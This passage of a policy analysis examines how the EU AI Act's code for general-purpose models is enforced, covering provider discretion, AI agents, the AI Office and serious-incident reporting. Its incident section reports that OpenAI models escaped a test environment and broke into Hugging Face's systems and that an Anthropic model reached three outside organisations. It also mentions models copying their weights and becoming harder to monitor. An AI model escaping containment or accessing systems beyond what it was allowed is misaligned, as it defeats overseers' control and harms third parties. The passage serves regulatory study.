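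The first example shows that companies sometimes use their discretion cautiously. The second is more worrying. If a provider relies on alignment as a safeguard while losing a way to check the model's reasoning, it has less evidence that the safeguard works.

Discretion also makes providers hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. It adds that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary releases and have less consistently covered "trusted access" programmes, which may change a model's risk considerably. If two providers put the same level of risk in different tiers, the AI Office can't easily tell which of them is being careless.

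On balance, letting companies propose the limits is tolerable for risks that have no public standard yet, provided the AI Office is willing to reject bad proposals. It is much harder to defend for discrimination, where EU law already has a test and a company's own tolerance for risk is irrelevant. The Charter binds the AI Office itself, as part of an EU institution. Measure 4.1 requires providers to justify their limits, and the Office could use that duty to ask which less harmful options a provider had considered and why it rejected them.

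### When a company weakens its own policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a very different version and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause that had made the first version famous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for the company's own safety work and a section on risk reports, which includes outside review. It covers reporting and outside review more than before. One appendix concerns commitments related to competitors.

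Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This fairly describes what the company had promised, and shows how little a voluntary policy can guarantee. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July and still calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

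Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, and the Code did not change when Anthropic changed its policy. Measure 4.2 still commits signatories not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, which is a version of the promise that Anthropic gave up. A company can also keep a separate framework for the AI Office, so a change in its public policy doesn't prove that it has changed what it tells the regulator.

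However, a signatory can also revise its acceptance criteria. It must keep the framework at least state-of-the-art, explain each change in a changelog, and send the new version to the AI Office. Officials will therefore know that a limit has changed and the company's stated reason. They will find it harder to object if several companies loosen their limits together, because the Code's "state of the art" only has to go beyond the methods that providers already accept. If those methods get weaker, the minimum that a provider has to exceed also falls.

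Competition is the most likely reason for a company to loosen its limits. A provider might argue that its model adds little danger because a rival has already released an equally capable one. The Code accepts this reasoning in one place, exempting a model from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. Its provisions on deciding whether to release a model refer to the risks "stemming from the model". The AI Office could read that as excluding the argument, but a provider could answer that very little risk stems from a model that adds nothing to the existing danger.

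A company could also leave the Code altogether. It would still have duties under Article 55, but it would not have to follow the Code's cycle. The Commission could no longer try to bring the company back by giving the Code general validity. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the EU's 2026 amendments deleted this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

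On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently decide to pause without a binding commitment, but it can then also decide by itself when to resume. Under Measure 4.2, it would first have to determine that the risk was acceptable and explain this to the AI Office.

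### AI agents

The Code's cycle assumes that a provider can assess a model, release it and check on it periodically. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make this harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt) argues that the AI Act treats AI as a fairly stable product with clear roles for those who build and use it. But an agent may plan, adapt and use outside tools, and several companies may share responsibility for what it does.

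The Code does better than the Act on some points. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act has relatively little on the malicious use of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. The Code's text supports this finding. It lists autonomy, tool use and "colluding" with other AI models as possible sources of systemic risk, and its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. It also gives examples of safeguards, including ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them, but providers may choose other safeguards.

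The framework mostly does not cover ordinary failures. In Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person. Risk tiers for weapons or cyberattacks would not cover that kind of unreliability. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, so the Act's stricter rules may not cover such failures either.

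Assigning responsibility is a bigger problem. Suppose a travel company connects an agent to its email and bank account, and the agent uses a model whose provider never tested it with those tools. Under the Code, a material change in the model's tools or in how others build it into products is a reason to update the Model Report. But the provider has to find out about the change first, and the travel company has made no commitments to the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen such information gaps. They also fear that the discretion the Code gives providers could weaken the constraints on agents.

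Two of the three work at The Future Society, and their funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, which both support AI safety work. The criticism of self-regulation therefore comes partly from the field that helped to shape the Code. The three conclude that occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring providers to monitor their models after release, including in agents they offer themselves. For agents built by other companies, the provider depends largely on feedback, incident reports and whatever those companies agree to share.

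## Who interprets and enforces the rules

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those inside agents. Its lawyers and engineers have to agree on what a phrase like "state of the art" requires of a particular company. Three other bodies now advise the Office or discuss the rules with it.

### The AI Office and the bodies around it

According to Uuk, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in July 2026, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists, and the number was due to pass 140. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers, so the unit would have about two to seven people per provider to read the Model Reports, question the company and run any tests.

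The Scientific Panel's 60 outside experts advise on which models belong in the stricter tier and how to evaluate them. The Commission recruited them largely from academia, public research and civil society. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but it can't give orders to companies. Members must have no ties to AI providers, and Article 68 requires them to publish a declaration of interests.

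That rule doesn't cover ties to advocacy groups or to the funders of AI safety research. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës has been executive director of The Future Society. Haas expected an epistemic community to gain lasting influence through posts like these. However, the backgrounds of two members don't show which way the whole 60-member panel leans, and the panel only advises.

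| Body | Members | Powers | Ties to AI providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | More than 125 staff | Investigates and enforces for the Commission | EU staff rules bar officials from handling matters in which they have a personal interest |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advises and sends alerts | Forbidden |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code, with the AI Office as chair | None of its own | Its members are the providers |
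| Advisory Forum | About 180 members from companies, universities and civil society | Advises the Commission and the AI Board | Allowed |

The Signatory Taskforce exists to help companies comply with the Code. The Act doesn't mention it, so it has no statutory powers, but its members can discuss with their regulator how to interpret a commitment before any dispute arises. Civil society groups complained about similar access while the chairs were drafting the Code.

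Those groups have seats in the Advisory Forum. A Portuguese member described its first meeting in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The Forum has eight American members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which is more than most EU countries have. To keep interests balanced, the Forum elects one co-chair from the commercial side and one from the non-commercial side. But members get no funding, which matters much less to a company that sends a salaried employee than to a small charity. In November, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office as the non-commercial co-chair. The Centre had fought to keep discrimination among the Code's named risks and is a critic of the final list.

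### From a question to a fine

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. It must consult the AI Board first. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, and ask for the source code or for access to the model through the provider's programming interface.

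The next step requires lawyers and evaluators to work together. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. A result like the one on Zero Energy would be a start, but lawyers would still have to connect the model's ability to a risk for the EU, and the company could point to its safeguards. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

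The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and a start-up with €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its annual turnover. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

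In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and plans to intensify them. Dialogue suits rules this vague because a company may not know what the AI Office expects until someone explains it. But outsiders can't see what the Office and the company agree on, and an Office with 36 evaluators may prefer dialogue because it takes less staff time than testing.

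Some AI safety organisations want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and that the EU needs its own means of checking claims about compute and evaluation results. In November the AI Office took a small step in that direction when the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of the most capable models.

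The AI Office also shares oversight with national authorities, which supervise many of the products built on a model. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents make this division less clear and could delay action. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, the cause may be the model, the software around it or the combination of the two, and each authority may wait for the other to investigate.

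### The requests of August 2026

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Peukert had counted 26 signatories of the Code a year earlier, so the Office probably also wrote to companies that hadn't signed.

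*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, is the best account of those requests. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, which gave him a direct view of the process, though the firm also sells help with it. He writes that the Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it has systemic risk, written the documentation, and appointed a representative. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

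Mätzler adds that providers should have signed the Code or be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If his paraphrase is accurate, the AI Office is already judging even companies that never signed the Code by its standards, as Ebers predicted.

The Office called its letter a "simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty and can be fined only for false or misleading answers. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for refusing a request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

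The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other companies' models. The chairs of the Code's safety groups had asked for the whistleblower channel. An anonymous report may be the only way officials can learn that a company's account of its testing is incomplete.

### Hugging Face and the "serious incident"

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI disclosed the same month. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

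The Commission seems to have relied at first on what the companies chose to reveal. The AI Office then judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. It had sent them by 9 October, the date of dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. No public record shows whether either company had filed an official incident report, but such reports are confidential, so either may have done so.

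Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition, which SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
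- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these. Nobody has reported injuries. A website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and a company can usually repair its servers, so the disruption would not be irreversible. If the models reached personal data, the incident might have led to a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Otherwise the case would depend on whether stolen data and weeks of repair work count as serious harm to property.

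The Code is clearer. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which expressly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights to outside systems. The drafters evidently had this kind of event in mind. OpenAI signed the Code, so on this reading it should have reported within five days of learning that its models were involved. A company that hadn't signed could argue that it only has to report events that lead to one of the four results listed in the Act.

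Official guidance doesn't resolve this. Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents apply only to high-risk systems under Article 73 and leave out the duty in Article 55. The Commission published a reporting form for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

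The definition follows product law in counting only harm that has happened. A model's escape from its test environment would alarm an AI safety researcher even if the model then did nothing, because the next escape may cause harm. For the same reason, aviation law requires airlines to report near misses as well as crashes. The Code partly covers such cases, because a provider must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its argument for releasing the model no longer holds, and an escape would surely be such a reason. But a clear duty to report near misses would be simpler and would mean officials are warned before harm occurs.

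### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both companies' models were in testing at the time, which poses a harder problem for the Commission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

The exclusion applies only before a model is on the market, and Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the company can't easily rely on the exclusion, even though this use was a test. Recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

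The Commission's case is weaker but not hopeless for a model that was never released. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support, because it exempts a provider's own model from the model rules only when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot may not qualify. However, a court is unlikely to let a recital override an express exclusion in an article.

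The Commission may try to avoid the problem by investigating how the companies assessed their risks instead of the break-ins themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the Code, under which a provider's duties begin during training, but it fits less well with the Act's basic structure, because a company becomes a "provider" by putting something on the market. The legislators combined parts of the AI safety researchers' approach, which would start supervision when the model is trained, with parts of the approach in most product law, which starts it at the point of sale.

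The Commission's questions to the two companies fit this broader approach. According to Uuk's newsletter, which summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor. That last question comes directly from AI safety research and concerns a safeguard that may be weakening, even though no damage has resulted yet.

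On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were "currently assessing the replies". Neither a request for information nor the opening of an investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

The DSA suggests how long the rest could take. Its strictest duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they were still useful because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it seriously. The AI Office has moved about as fast so far, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports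 criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### A commentary by lawyers from the AI safety field

Since the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on any of these questions, companies and officials have to rely on other interpretations. Some come from the Commission, including its guidelines and its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, and others come from scholars. In Germany and several other European countries, judges and officials routinely consult commentaries, reference works that explain a law article by article.

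In April 2026 the Institute for Law & AI announced the first legal commentary devoted entirely to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The editors began by publishing the part on Chapter V, which contains most of those rules. The institute produces the commentary with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The general editor, Christoph Winter, links the two partners, since he directs the institute and is an assistant professor at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the Scientific Panel, has long worked at the Leverhulme Centre.

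The Commentary combines the two fields more completely than any of the official bodies. Its form comes from European legal scholarship, and its subject reflects AI safety concerns, since the institute justifies the focus on general-purpose models partly by the harm that those with systemic risk could cause. The institute began as the Legal Priorities Project, which grew out of effective altruism, while the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, paid to create the Cambridge centre. The announcement names no contributors besides Winter and gives no details of who funded the Commentary.

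Its stated method is cautious. Winter says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Contributors are supposed to show where the text is clear and where it isn't, give the best arguments on each side, and say when they favour one. For the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk, a contributor would lay out the category, level and broad readings before choosing among them, if they chose at all. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, argue for a particular result.

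A commentary that doesn't take sides is useful to a regulator who hasn't decided yet, and it reflects how unsettled such a new law is. It can still influence the outcome, because its contributors decide which arguments are strongest, and a busy official or judge may never look for others. If most contributors come from one field, they may overlook a reading that a discrimination lawyer would consider obvious. The best protection against such gaps would be a rival commentary by fundamental-rights scholars.

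### Standards

The legislators expected technical standards to eventually replace the Code. So far the European standards bodies have produced none for general-purpose models, and the Commission doesn't appear to have asked for any. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated July 2025) explains that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, though the Commission may ask for more standards later.

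Even that work is late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. The joint committee, JTC 21, missed that date, and by then it expected to finish most of them only after August 2026. Once experts agree on a draft, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission then checks the result against the law. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and allowed the same 23 months, the standard would be due in December 2028, not counting any delay.

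A standard would be more useful to companies than the Code because it would carry a presumption of conformity, but it would be harder to write than most standards. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and any laboratory can check it. They doubt that experts could find similar numbers even for high-risk systems, which at least have a defined use. For a general-purpose model, the committee would have to define "acceptable" systemic risk in testable terms and reach a consensus on the definition, which the chairs of the Code never had to do.
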